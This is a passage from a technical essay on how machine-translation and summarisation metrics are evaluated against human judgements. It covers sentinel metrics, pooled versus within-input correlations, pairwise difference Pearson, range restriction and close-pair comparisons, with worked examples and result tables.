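| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) | 0.020 (22) |

XCOMET-Ensemble and MetricX-23 are large learned metrics, and GEMBA-MQM is a prompt that asks GPT-4 to mark the errors in a translation. Of the 32 metrics in the task, 28 had a lower pooled correlation than the sentinel that uses only the source text and not the translation. The within-system correlation has the same weakness because it also compares outputs for different inputs.

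Within inputs, the source-only and reference-only sentinels necessarily come last, because they give every translation of a sentence the same score. The translation-only sentinel drops to the same rank as BLEU, which suggests that scoring fluency and grammar alone is enough to match a weak metric.

Squaring the source-only sentinel's pooled correlation also gives a minimum for the share of variance in human scores that lies between inputs. This minimum is 29% for Chinese to English (0.540 squared), 22% for English to German and 11% for Hebrew to English, so pooling probably distorts some datasets much more than others.

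Changing the coefficient doesn't solve the problem. When Perrella and colleagues replaced Pearson's $r$ with Kendall's $\tau$, the sentinels again ranked lower when the correlation was computed within each input than when it was pooled across inputs. In one language pair, the translation-only sentinel fell from eighth place to 17th.

The official 2023 ranking for individual translations averaged the pooled Pearson correlation with a measure that compares only translations of the same sentence. Averaging lowered the source-only and reference-only sentinels to 32nd and 33rd of 35, but the translation-only sentinel still came tenth, just above COMET.

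Perrella and colleagues conclude that pooled and within-system correlations favour metrics trained to imitate human ratings over word-overlap metrics and prompted language models. They recommend grouping translations by source sentence before calculating correlations for individual translations.

In early WMT evaluations, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so the organisers could only compare metrics with human judgements within a sentence. They could compare across sentences once annotators started to give each translation its own score. The organisers switched to pooling in 2021, arguing that each of the other groupings would give only a partial view, and they chose pooling again in 2023.

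The choice of grouping can change which metric ranks first, even when none of the metrics was designed to test this effect. In the rankings for WMT 2022 English to German in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, one version of Google's MetricX comes first within inputs, with a correlation of 0.468, and fifth when pooled, with 0.501. Its correlation rises with pooling, but its rank falls because other metrics gain more from the differences between inputs.

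### Do learned metrics rely on difficulty?

A learned metric can pick up any text feature that correlates with low human scores in its training data. Perrella and colleagues give the example of a metric that scores translations lower when they contain many names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, this raises the metric's pooled correlation. It makes no difference when comparing translations of the same sentence, because they should all contain the same names.

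The researchers correlated the 2023 metrics with the sentinels to look for such habits. Only XCOMET-Ensemble, MetricX-23 and their two reference-free versions beat the sentinels in the pooled ranking. These four correlated with the source-only sentinel at 0.69 to 0.75, but with the human scores at only 0.63 to 0.65.

This is suggestive but hard to interpret. The human scores correlate with the source-only sentinel at 0.54, and noise in the ratings lowers that figure, so even a perfect metric would correlate with the sentinel to some extent. The four metrics are also similar in design to the sentinels and were trained on largely the same data, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge.

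XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although human annotators rated many of those translations as perfect or nearly so. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so giving all of them lower scores improves the pooled correlation, even though the good ones are scored too low.

XCOMET-Ensemble still ranks second for Chinese to English and joint first for English to German when we compare only translations of the same input, so it clearly does more than estimate how difficult each input is. But we can't tell from the pooled figure how much of its success comes from estimating difficulty and how much from distinguishing better translations of an input from worse ones.

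GEMBA-MQM, by contrast, rises from seventh when pooled to joint first within inputs. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, which was not specifically trained on human ratings, is less likely to have learned which sentences tend to score badly. Another possible reason is that GEMBA-MQM's scores are less comparable across sentences, which would be a real weakness in some uses.

Separating the groupings may also explain why the organisers of the 2023 task found that the metric prismSrc had a moderate correlation across translations but a negative one across systems. For Chinese to English, its correlation is 0.22 when pooled but only 0.08 within inputs, close to the sentinels' zero. Much of its apparent success with individual translations seems to come from differences between sentences, which cancel out when systems are compared on the same test set.

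### Correlating differences within each input

The ordinary within-input correlation removes the effect of difficulty, but each input's correlation is computed from only one point per system, and all inputs count equally in the average. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except one with a trivial slip, that slip determines the sentence's correlation and counts as much in the average as a disastrous error in another sentence.

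Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) to avoid this. They start from the fact that the Pearson correlation of two lists equals the correlation of all the pairwise differences within those lists. Taking differences doubles both variances and the covariance, so the correlation stays the same.

A pooled correlation is therefore equivalent to comparing every output with every other output, including outputs for different inputs. With $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, the share of pairs that belong to the same input is $(N-1)/(NM-1)$. For the 14 systems and 1,315 inputs of WMT 2022 English to German, that is 0.07%. PDP keeps these pairs and drops the rest. The calculation has three steps:

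1. For each input, take every pair of systems and subtract one metric score from the other. Do the same with the human scores, in the same order.
2. Put the differences from all inputs into one list, with each pair in both orders so that the result doesn't depend on which system comes first.
3. Calculate a single Pearson correlation over the list.

Since each difference appears with both signs, the means are zero and the formula reduces to

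$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{i<k}(x_{ij}-x_{kj})(z_{ij}-z_{kj})}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i<k}(x_{ij}-x_{kj})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{i<k}(z_{ij}-z_{kj})^2}}$$

where $i$ and $k$ are two systems and $j$ is the input. If every input has the same number of outputs, there is a shortcut that gives the same value: subtract each input's average from its scores, then calculate the pooled correlation.

For example, raters and a metric might both score three systems, A, B and C, on two inputs. The raters subtract 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, so a perfect output scores 0. On input 1, the raters give A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and −1, and the metric gives them 90, 90 and 92. On input 2, the raters give them 0, −5 and −10, and the metric gives them 90, 70 and 50.

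| Pair | Human difference | Metric difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, A − C | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Input 1, B − C | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Input 2, A − B | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Input 2, A − C | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Input 2, B − C | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The products add up to 596. The squared differences add up to 152 for the human scores and 2,408 for the metric, so PDP is $596/\sqrt{152 \times 2408}$, or 0.99. The ordinary within-input correlation is −1 for input 1 and 1 for input 2, with an average of 0. (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* bases its measure of annotation savings on the same differences, but correlates each pair of systems separately.)

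### How the sentinels score on differences

Dilanni and Deutsch tested PDP on the WMT 2024 data, which include versions of the three sentinels. They compared it with the pooled and within-input Pearson correlations and with pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy here is how often the metric orders two translations of the same sentence as the raters do, counting correctly predicted ties as right. Ranks are out of 26.

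| Sentinel and language pair | Pooled | Within-input | Pairwise accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, English–German | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| Reference-only, English–German | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| Translation-only, English–German | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Translation-only, Japanese–Chinese | 0.262 (19) | 0.140 (22) | 0.481 (12) | 0.108 (21) |
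| Translation-only, English–Spanish | 0.264 (8) | 0.198 (11) | 0.683 (10) | 0.229 (7) |

PDP gives the source-only and reference-only sentinels zero, as any comparison within inputs should. Dilanni and Deutsch argue that the translation-only sentinel should also rank well below the best metrics, since it can't check meaning. Of the four measures, PDP ranks it lowest for English to German but highest for English to Spanish, and the ordinary within-input correlation ranks it slightly lower than PDP does for Japanese to Chinese. Dilanni and Deutsch consider the Spanish result less reliable because many of the translations had perfect human scores. PDP therefore clearly handles this sentinel better than the simpler within-input correlation in only one of the three language pairs.

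A test with human ratings gives PDP better support. The WMT 2023 data include two further rounds of human annotation, which Dilanni and Deutsch treated as metrics. If people judge translations better than metrics do, these rounds should rank highest. For English to German, they ranked first and second out of 34 by PDP, but ninth and 15th by the within-input correlation. The difference was smaller for Chinese to English, where they ranked second and fifth by PDP and fourth and fifth by the within-input correlation.

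### How much large differences count

PDP gives large differences much more weight than small ones. A pair of outputs whose human scores differ by 25 error points contributes 625 times as much to the sum of squared human score differences as a pair whose scores differ by 1 point. Pairwise accuracy counts both pairs equally.

Dilanni and Deutsch used the experts' annotations for English to German to construct an artificial metric for each category of error, one that detects that category perfectly and ignores everything else. Under PDP, the scores of these metrics had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average severity of the errors they detect and 0.40 with the number of errors. Under pairwise accuracy, the correlations were 0.30 with severity and 0.66 with number.

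For example, the annotators marked 1,884 punctuation errors, worth 0.14 points each on average. The metric that detects only these errors came third of 23 by pairwise accuracy but 15th by PDP. The annotators also marked 39 outputs, at 25 points each, as "non-translation", the label for text too poor to count as a translation. The metric that detects only non-translations came 16th by pairwise accuracy but second by PDP, with a correlation of 0.46.

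Dilanni and Deutsch see this as an advantage, because a metric that misses a ruined translation has failed more seriously than one that misses a comma error. But a few dozen outputs can strongly influence the result. A metric could get a respectable PDP by detecting complete failures and still be no help in choosing between two decent translations. Pairwise accuracy or the ordinary within-input correlation may suit that use better.

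Dilanni and Deutsch's noise tests show the same sensitivity. They treated the human scores as a perfect metric, changed them in various ways and recorded how far each measure fell. PDP and the pooled correlation fell more than the other two measures when there was a single extreme value, but less when random noise was spread over all scores. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this trade-off worthwhile because researchers can find extreme values by inspecting the data and limit their size. That is a reasonable way to treat a faulty score, but the score for a genuine non-translation can be correct and still have a large influence.

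When the researchers added a bonus to all of one system's scores, PDP also changed less than the ordinary within-input correlation. They count this in its favour, because system-level correlations exist to detect such bias. But a metric that favours one system is a problem for someone choosing among different systems' outputs for one input, and PDP may understate it.

### When pooling is the right choice

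A pooled correlation is appropriate when a metric will be used with a fixed pass mark. For example, a publisher might release machine translations that score above the mark without human review. The metric's scores must then be comparable across sentences, as well as ranking the translations of each sentence correctly.

Two of the three invented metrics show why. If a translation needs a human score of at least 4 to be good enough, three of the nine qualify: C's translation of sentence 2, and B's and C's translations of sentence 3. With a pass mark of 45, the ranking metric accepts C's translation of every sentence. With a pass mark of 50, the difficulty metric accepts all three translations of sentence 3, the easy one. In both cases the accepted translations have human scores of 3, 4 and 5, so each metric accepts two good translations and one bad one, and rejects one good one. The two metrics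 are equally useful for this purpose, as their equal pooled correlations imply. Their within-input correlations, 1 for the ranking metric and 0 for the difficulty metric, would wrongly suggest that the ranking metric is more useful.

Perrella and colleagues accept that grouping by source sentence can't test this ability. They think meta-evaluation should cover it, but leave a fairer test to future work. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal and Farinhas (2024) checked whether metrics could identify translations in which human annotators had found no errors, which is close to testing a pass mark. They found that current metrics often overestimate or underestimate quality.

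Pooling also uses many more data points in each correlation. This may help to explain why Gao and colleagues found the pooled Pearson correlation to be the most stable measure, but stability doesn't show that a measure rewards the right thing. For example, the source-only sentinel could get almost the same high score on every half of a dataset. Pooling also doesn't always separate metrics better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* found a greater number of significant differences between metrics with the within-input correlation than with the pooled one on all six of its WMT datasets. For WMT 2022 English to German, the within-input correlation separated 421 of the 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 365 for the pooled correlation and 403 for PDP.

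A metric that depends on input difficulty is risky even when used to set a pass mark. It works as long as hard inputs lead to bad outputs, so it may stop working when a better system is introduced. For example, a metric that marks down every long translation would keep rejecting long translations even if a new system got them right. A high pooled correlation with a within-input correlation near zero is a sign of this risk, but users can see it only if researchers report both correlations.

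## What a narrow range of quality does to the correlation

A correlation also depends on how far apart the tested systems or outputs are in quality. A metric can easily separate a terrible translation system from an excellent one and still do little better than chance at ranking two excellent ones. Its correlation is therefore high in a study that covers the full range of quality, where most comparisons are easy, and low in a study of only the best systems, even if its errors are no larger. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it can occur with any of the four groupings.

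Validation studies usually cover systems of very mixed quality, but researchers mostly use metrics to compare a new system with a strong earlier one. The published correlation therefore tends to come from easier comparisons than the ones researchers make with the metric.

### A formula for selection on one variable

Let $z$ be a system's human score and $x$ its metric score. Over a broad population of systems, the two have a correlation of $r$ and standard deviations of $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_x$. If the metric score rises in a straight line with the human score, apart from some error, then

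$$x = a + bz + \varepsilon, \qquad b = r\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_z}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = \sigma_x^2\,(1-r^2)$$

The slope $b$ is the average rise in the metric score for each point of human score, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the metric score that the human score doesn't predict.

Now keep only the systems within a narrower band of human scores, so that the standard deviation of $z$ falls from $\sigma_z$ to $u\sigma_z$. A value of $u$ = 0.5 means that the remaining systems are half as spread out as the full population. Since we chose them by their human scores alone, the slope and the size of the error stay the same. Among the remaining systems, the covariance of the two scores is the slope times the new variance of $z$:

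$$\mathrm{Cov}'(x,z) = b\,u^2\sigma_z^2 = r\,u^2\,\sigma_x\sigma_z$$

The variance of the metric scores is the part due to the human scores plus the error:

$$\mathrm{Var}'(x) = b^2u^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_x^2(1-r^2) = \sigma_x^2\,(1 - r^2 + r^2u^2)$$

Dividing the covariance by the two new standard deviations gives the restricted correlation:

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

For a metric with $r$ = 0.9, halving the spread gives $0.45/\sqrt{0.3925}$, or 0.72. Cutting it to a quarter gives $0.225/\sqrt{0.2406}$, or 0.46.

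Narrowing the range doesn't make the metric less accurate. If its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points over the full population, its typical error (the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$) is $10\sqrt{1-0.81}$, or 4.4 points, however narrow the range.

| Spread of human scores ($u$) | Spread of metric scores due to quality | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
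| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.20 |

The correlation depends on the ratio of the second column to the third. Rearranging the formula shows that this ratio shrinks in exact proportion to $u$:

$$\frac{r'}{\sqrt{1-r'^2}} = u\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Range restriction alone doesn't change the order of metrics tested on the same systems, since it multiplies every metric's ratio by the same $u$. Comparisons between datasets are much less reliable. A metric with a full-range correlation of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.46 on systems with a quarter of the spread, so it looks worse than a metric with a correlation of 0.6 on a full range.

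The formula is much older than automatic metrics. Karl Pearson studied the effect of selection on correlation in a 1902 biological paper, *On the Influence of Natural Selection on the Variability and Correlation of Organs*, and argued that if local races of a species are the result of natural selection, the correlations between their organs must in general differ. Psychologists later had the same problem with entrance tests, because a college or an employer only finds out how well people do if it admits or hires them. The best-known treatment is *Personnel Selection* (1949) by Robert L. Thorndike, the son of the E. L. Thorndike who wrote about averages and individuals in 1939.

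### Correcting for a narrow range

Psychologists usually want to run the formula backwards. They have the correlation among admitted applicants and want to estimate it for all applicants. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{r'}{\sqrt{r'^2 + u^2(1-r'^2)}}$$

With $r'$ = 0.46 and $u$ = 0.25, the formula gives 0.90. A researcher who had tested a metric only on strong systems could use the formula to estimate the correlation over a wider range of quality, given the standard deviation of human scores in that range.

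The correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line over the whole range, that the error is equally large at every level of quality, and that the selection depends only on the human scores. The scores don't need to be normally distributed. If the selection depends only on the metric scores instead, the same formula holds with the two variables exchanged, so that $u$ refers to the spread of metric scores.

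Metrics can easily violate the first two assumptions. Wei's plots of sentence-level BLEU, for example, showed a clear difference between the good third of translations and the rest, but almost none between the bad and average thirds. Correcting from the lower two thirds would mean assuming that BLEU is equally uninformative about good translations, so the corrected correlation would be too low.

Small samples also make the correction unreliable. With $u$ = 0.25, it turns observed correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 into 0.37, 0.78 and 0.95. With only a few systems, chance could produce any of the three observed values, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

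If the systems are close in true quality, noise in the human ratings makes the correlation fall further than the formula predicts. The formula applies when systems are selected by the scores that raters gave them, but when true differences shrink, the noise in the ratings does not. Suppose that true differences account for 90% of the variance in human scores over the full range. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to a quarter of its original value, they account for only 36%, and a metric's correlation with the ratings falls from 0.90 to 0.36, rather than to the 0.46 that the formula gives.

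Even an accurate correction for a narrow range is not always appropriate. A college that wants to know how well a test works for all its applicants needs the full-range correlation. A research group choosing between two strong translation systems needs the correlation for strong systems, and correcting it upwards would make the metric look more useful than it is.

Larger test sets would do little to improve a metric's ranking of systems that are close in quality, because most of the error Wei and Jia measured was bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

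### The dispute over strong summaries

Summarisation researchers have argued about whether metrics become less reliable as outputs improve or whether the outputs' narrow range of quality explains the low correlations. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the human ratings then used to test metrics came from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), a summarisation competition. Most of those summaries were mediocre by 2019 standards, and nobody had rated better ones on the same scale.

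Peyrard therefore compared metrics with each other. He generated about 1,763 summaries per topic, ranging from random ones to ones with nearly the best possible score on each of five metrics. To do this he used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate summaries and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For the top range, he kept only the summaries that scored higher than LexRank, an older summarisation program, on at least one metric, about 102 per topic.

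The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between some of the metrics, averaged over topics. ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two summaries share in the same order, and JS-2 compares how often word pairs occur.

| Metrics compared | Whole range | TAC summaries | Top range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
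| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.06 |

In the top range, six of the ten pairs were negatively correlated. Peyrard concluded that the choice of metric would strongly affect which summaries and systems looked best, and called for human ratings of high-scoring summaries to find out which metrics to trust.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, replied that the top range is also narrow. They averaged six metrics to give each summary an overall score, then divided the range of scores for each document into three bins of equal width. They used a sample of Peyrard's TAC summaries and a new set of summaries, generated in the same way, for CNN and Daily Mail articles.

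| Metrics compared | Whole range | Low third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1, TAC | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, TAC | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Average of all 15 pairs, TAC | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 15 pairs, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

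Agreement was much lower in every third than over the whole range. The top third was not consistently the worst, and on TAC it had the highest average. When Bhandari and colleagues removed the bottom third and then the middle third, as a study of increasingly good summaries would, the $\tau$ between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 fell from 0.57 to 0.49 and then 0.29. Each step narrowed the range as well as raising the quality, so the fall can't be attributed to higher quality alone.

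A rough calculation supports their explanation. If scores are normally distributed, $\tau$ equals $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so an average $\tau$ of 0.67 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.87. If all six metrics correlate with one another at that value, and each bin has a third of the full spread in their average score, each pair's correlation within a bin should be about 0.38, or a $\tau$ of 0.25. The observed averages on TAC were 0.28 to 0.40. For CNN/Daily Mail, the calculation gives a $\tau$ of 0.32, and the observed averages were 0.37 to 0.47. The disagreement within the bins is therefore no greater than the narrower range alone would produce.

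Binning by the average of the metrics lowers their agreement more than binning by human scores would, because it holds the metrics' total nearly constant within each bin. If two metrics have a fixed total, one has to go down when the other goes up. With six equally correlated metrics and an extremely narrow bin, every pair would have a correlation of −0.2, no matter how well the metrics agreed over the full range.

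Bhandari and colleagues also kept only the values of $\tau$ that were statistically significant. In a bin of 100 summaries, that excludes values between about −0.13 and 0.13, so the averages omit the documents on which the correlation between two metrics was closest to zero. If most of the true correlations are weakly positive, leaving these documents out makes the agreement within the bins look stronger than it was.

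### Whether width explains the negative correlations

Peyrard anticipated the objection about range. His top range covered 38% of the distance from the lowest score to the highest, while the TAC summaries covered 35% and still showed strong agreement. The top range also contained more summaries per topic, about 102 compared with 50. He argued that neither the width of the range nor the sample size could explain the difference in agreement.

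This argument is weaker than it seems, because correlation depends on the standard deviation of the scores, not their range. A few exceptional summaries can widen the range of scores without adding much to their standard deviation. The top range contained only about 6% of the generated summaries, and most of those may have scored just above LexRank.

Even so, a narrower range alone probably doesn't explain a correlation below zero. If scores are normally distributed, the average $\tau$ of 0.75 over the whole range corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.92. Keeping only the top 6% on one metric would reduce that metric's standard deviation to 0.38 of its original value, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.67 within that group.

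Peyrard's selection rule may explain some of the rest. A summary entered the top range if it beat LexRank on any one metric, so a summary with a low score on one metric could enter only if it had a high score on another. If two unrelated metrics have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only summaries that score above 80 on at least one are kept, the correlation among those summaries is −0.57, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Peyrard's metrics were far from unrelated, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction. The genetic algorithm could have added to the effect, since it pushed each group of summaries towards a high score on one particular metric.

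The two papers also disagree about another of Peyrard's tests. He picked a summary at random, found all the summaries that beat it on at least one of five metrics, and calculated what share of them beat it on all five. The share fell quickly as the chosen summary got better, which he took as a sign that metrics no longer agree on what counts as an improvement. Bhandari and colleagues object that the share would fall anyway, and replaced the metric scores with random numbers to check. A simple calculation supports their objection. Five independent random scores agree equally badly at every level, yet the share falls from 0.33 for a summary that is better than 20% of the others on each score to 0.03 for one that is better than 50% and 0.0005 for one that is better than 80%.

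Bhandari and colleagues found that, apart from the effect of the width of the quality range, metrics agreed more on documents that were easy to summarise and less when the reference summary used words that didn't occur in the document.

Both papers compare metrics with each other, which can't show whether any of them is right. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L agree closely even in a narrow range because they count much the same words, and they would still do so if both were wrong. On the TAC summaries, Peyrard's five metrics had a $\tau$ of only 0.35 to 0.48 with human ratings. His call for human ratings of strong summaries is therefore still sound, even though his data don't show that strong summaries are a special problem.

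### The best systems at WMT 2019

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, tested whether correlation declines as the range of quality narrows. For each language pair, they ranked the translation systems by human score and calculated each metric's system-level Pearson correlation over all of them, then recalculated it as they removed the weakest systems, until only the best four remained. For English to German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 over all 22 systems, below 0.5 for the best ten and below zero for the best four, though part of the fall came from removing one exceptionally weak system.

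The correlations declined in this way for seven of the 18 language pairs. The organisers concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. They also noted that a metric correlates with human scores more easily when the systems differ widely in quality.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked whether the decline was due to quality. If metrics fail on strong systems, the decline should be steepest for the four language pairs in which the best systems were close to human translators. The correlations fell for German to English and English to German, but stayed the same for English to Russian and rose for English to Chinese. They also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

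Removing weak systems changes the number of systems, their spread and their average quality. Mathur and colleagues kept the number constant by using a rolling window. They calculated the correlation over the worst four systems, then moved the window up one system at a time until it covered the best four. They repeated this with windows of eight.

For German to English, BLEU and chrF had a perfect correlation with human scores over the systems ranked second to fifth, but a correlation of −1 over the top four. ESIM, a learned metric, showed the opposite pattern. Correlations over windows of eight systems were steadier, but they did not consistently rise or fall with system quality across the language pairs.

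Such swings are normal with four systems. If a metric's scores were normally distributed and independent of the human scores, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely for a sample of four. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be low because the systems in a window are so close in quality. In the extreme case, the human scores of all four don't differ significantly, so there is no real order for the metric to reproduce.

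A rolling window keeps the number of systems constant but not their spread in quality, so it doesn't fully separate how close the systems are from how good they are. Mathur and colleagues also consider 10 to 15 systems per language pair too few for this method to show whether metrics get worse as systems improve. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence for a decline but doesn't show that there is none. For single sentences, Mathur and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fomicheva and Specia, which found that metrics were better at distinguishing among good translations than among bad ones.

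### Pairs of systems with close scores

Researchers comparing two systems with a metric can see the gap in metric scores but not the gap in human scores. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) therefore calculated the system-level $\tau$ from only those pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by less than a chosen limit. They then raised the limit until it included all pairs.

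Deutsch and colleagues used SummEval and REALSumm, a similar set of news summaries from 25 systems. The systems in both are diverse, and on REALSumm their ROUGE scores fall into low, middle and high groups about 5 points apart. Deutsch and colleagues also surveyed recent summarisation papers that used the same news articles, and found that the average improvement over earlier systems was only 0.5 points on ROUGE-1.

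| Metric and dataset | $\tau$ on all pairs | $\tau$ on close pairs | Definition of close |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 | Closest fifth of pairs |
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 | Gap of up to 0.5 points |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 | Gap of up to 0.5 points |

When two systems differed by the size of improvement that papers typically report, ROUGE-1 agreed with human raters on which was better about half the time, as expected by chance. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that ROUGE's fairly high overall correlation comes mostly from pairs of systems that are easy to rank.

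These figures come from few comparisons. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains 24 pairs, and about as many pairs differ by less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered 13 of the 24 pairs correctly and 11 wrongly, while BERTScore's 0.42 means 17 right and 7 wrong. Either figure would change considerably if the human judgements of a few pairs were different. Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may not be enough human ratings to tell which of two close systems is better, and call their results the best estimates available.

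### What a good metric would score on close pairs

Even a very good metric would do badly on such pairs, and we can calculate how badly. Take two systems at random and let $g$ be the difference between their metric scores, in units of the standard deviation of all such differences. If metric and human scores are jointly normal with a correlation of $r$, the difference in human scores has a mean of $rg$ and a variance of $1-r^2$, in its own standard units. The metric orders the pair correctly if that difference has the same sign as $g$, so for a positive $g$

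$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A value of $\tau$ for pairs with that gap follows as $2P - 1$. For a metric with $r$ = 0.9:

| Gap ($g$) | Pairs in the correct order | Expected $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.96 |

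The same metric ranks almost every pair correctly in one set and does little better than chance in another. Its overall correlation of 0.9 is little guide to how it will do on a particular pair unless one also knows the gap in quality between the two members.

We can use the formula to check whether the metrics in the SummEval test did worse on close pairs than expected from their overall results. BERTScore's $\tau$ of 0.77 on all pairs corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.94. The closest fifth of pairs have gaps of up to 0.25 standard deviations, and averaging the formula over those gaps gives an expected $\tau$ of 0.26. BERTScore's actual value was 0.42, so it fell less than expected. ROUGE-1 had a $\tau$ of 0.45 on all pairs, which gives an expected value of 0.09 on the closest fifth, and its actual value was 0.08.

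On REALSumm, ROUGE-1 did slightly worse than the calculation suggests. Its $\tau$ of 0.73 on all pairs implies about 0.11 on the closest tenth of pairs and 0.22 on the closest fifth. The observed value was zero for gaps of up to 0.5 points. With so few pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. The expected values are also approximate, because the systems form clusters instead of following a normal distribution.

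The formula can also be used to estimate how far apart two systems must be for ROUGE-1 to rank them reliably. If a fifth of SummEval's pairs are within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, the standard deviation of the differences is about 2 points. ROUGE-1 would then order 95% of pairs correctly only at a gap of nearly 4 points, about eight times the average improvement in the survey. This is consistent with Deutsch and colleagues' observation that ROUGE ranks systems correctly when they are 5 to 10 points apart.

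### Statistical artefact or real weakness

A narrow range of quality predictably lowers the correlation, so a low correlation among systems of similar quality doesn't show that the metric is especially weak at comparing them. Showing that would require a larger typical error among strong systems than among weak ones, or a correlation well below the one the formula predicts. Neither the WMT 2019 results nor those on summarisation systems of similar quality provide good evidence of such a weakness.

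The low value also accurately reflects how well the metric performs on the comparisons people actually make. A research group with a gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points can't rely on a correlation that comes mostly from pairs of systems 5 points apart. The group is equally likely to choose the worse system whether the metric has become less accurate or the task has become harder.

Mathur and colleagues measured this chance more directly. They took 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019 and checked how human raters judged pairs with a given BLEU gap.

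| Difference in BLEU | Human ratings |
|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | One system significantly better in about half of pairs |
| Significant, under 3 points | No significant difference in more than half of pairs |
| 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of pairs |

Most papers report gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, but only about half of gains that size correspond to a significant improvement in human ratings. Some pairs of systems without a significant difference in ratings may still differ in quality, because the number of ratings limits what a significance test can detect. chrF and ESIM made fewer errors than BLEU, but Mathur and colleagues thought that even with these metrics, only a very large gap in scores would guarantee a real improvement.

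Deutsch and colleagues argue that because metrics correlate moderately with human judgement over a wide range of quality, steady increases in metric scores over several years probably mean that systems have improved, even if many of the individual steps were not real improvements. Ten gains of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points add up to 5 points, and ROUGE usually ranks systems that far apart correctly. This assumes that developers haven't raised the scores by exploiting the metric's biases, because those errors would accumulate along with the gains.

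Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, suggest testing metrics in stages of increasing difficulty. A metric should first detect serious damage to a summary, such as a wrong name, and then rank systems of varied quality. Researchers would next test it on current systems of similar quality, which would require them to keep collecting new human ratings. In the last stage, the metric would have to reproduce people's preferences between individual summaries and identify smaller faults.

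When systems are close in quality, Deutsch and colleagues recommend asking raters to compare two summaries directly instead of scoring each separately. They also want anyone who proposes a metric to report its correlation for several sizes of gap between systems, so that users can look up how often human raters would agree with an improvement as large as theirs.

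## How outliers and the choice of systems move the result

A single very weak system can widen the range of quality enough to greatly change a metric's correlation with human judgement. If a metric can't rank five good systems correctly but gives a very bad sixth one a much lower score, its Pearson correlation over all six can be close to 1.

### One poor system among five close ones

Suppose raters and a metric both score five systems, A to E, that are close in quality, and then a much worse system, F.

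| System | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 40 |
| Metric score | 50 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 50 | 30 |

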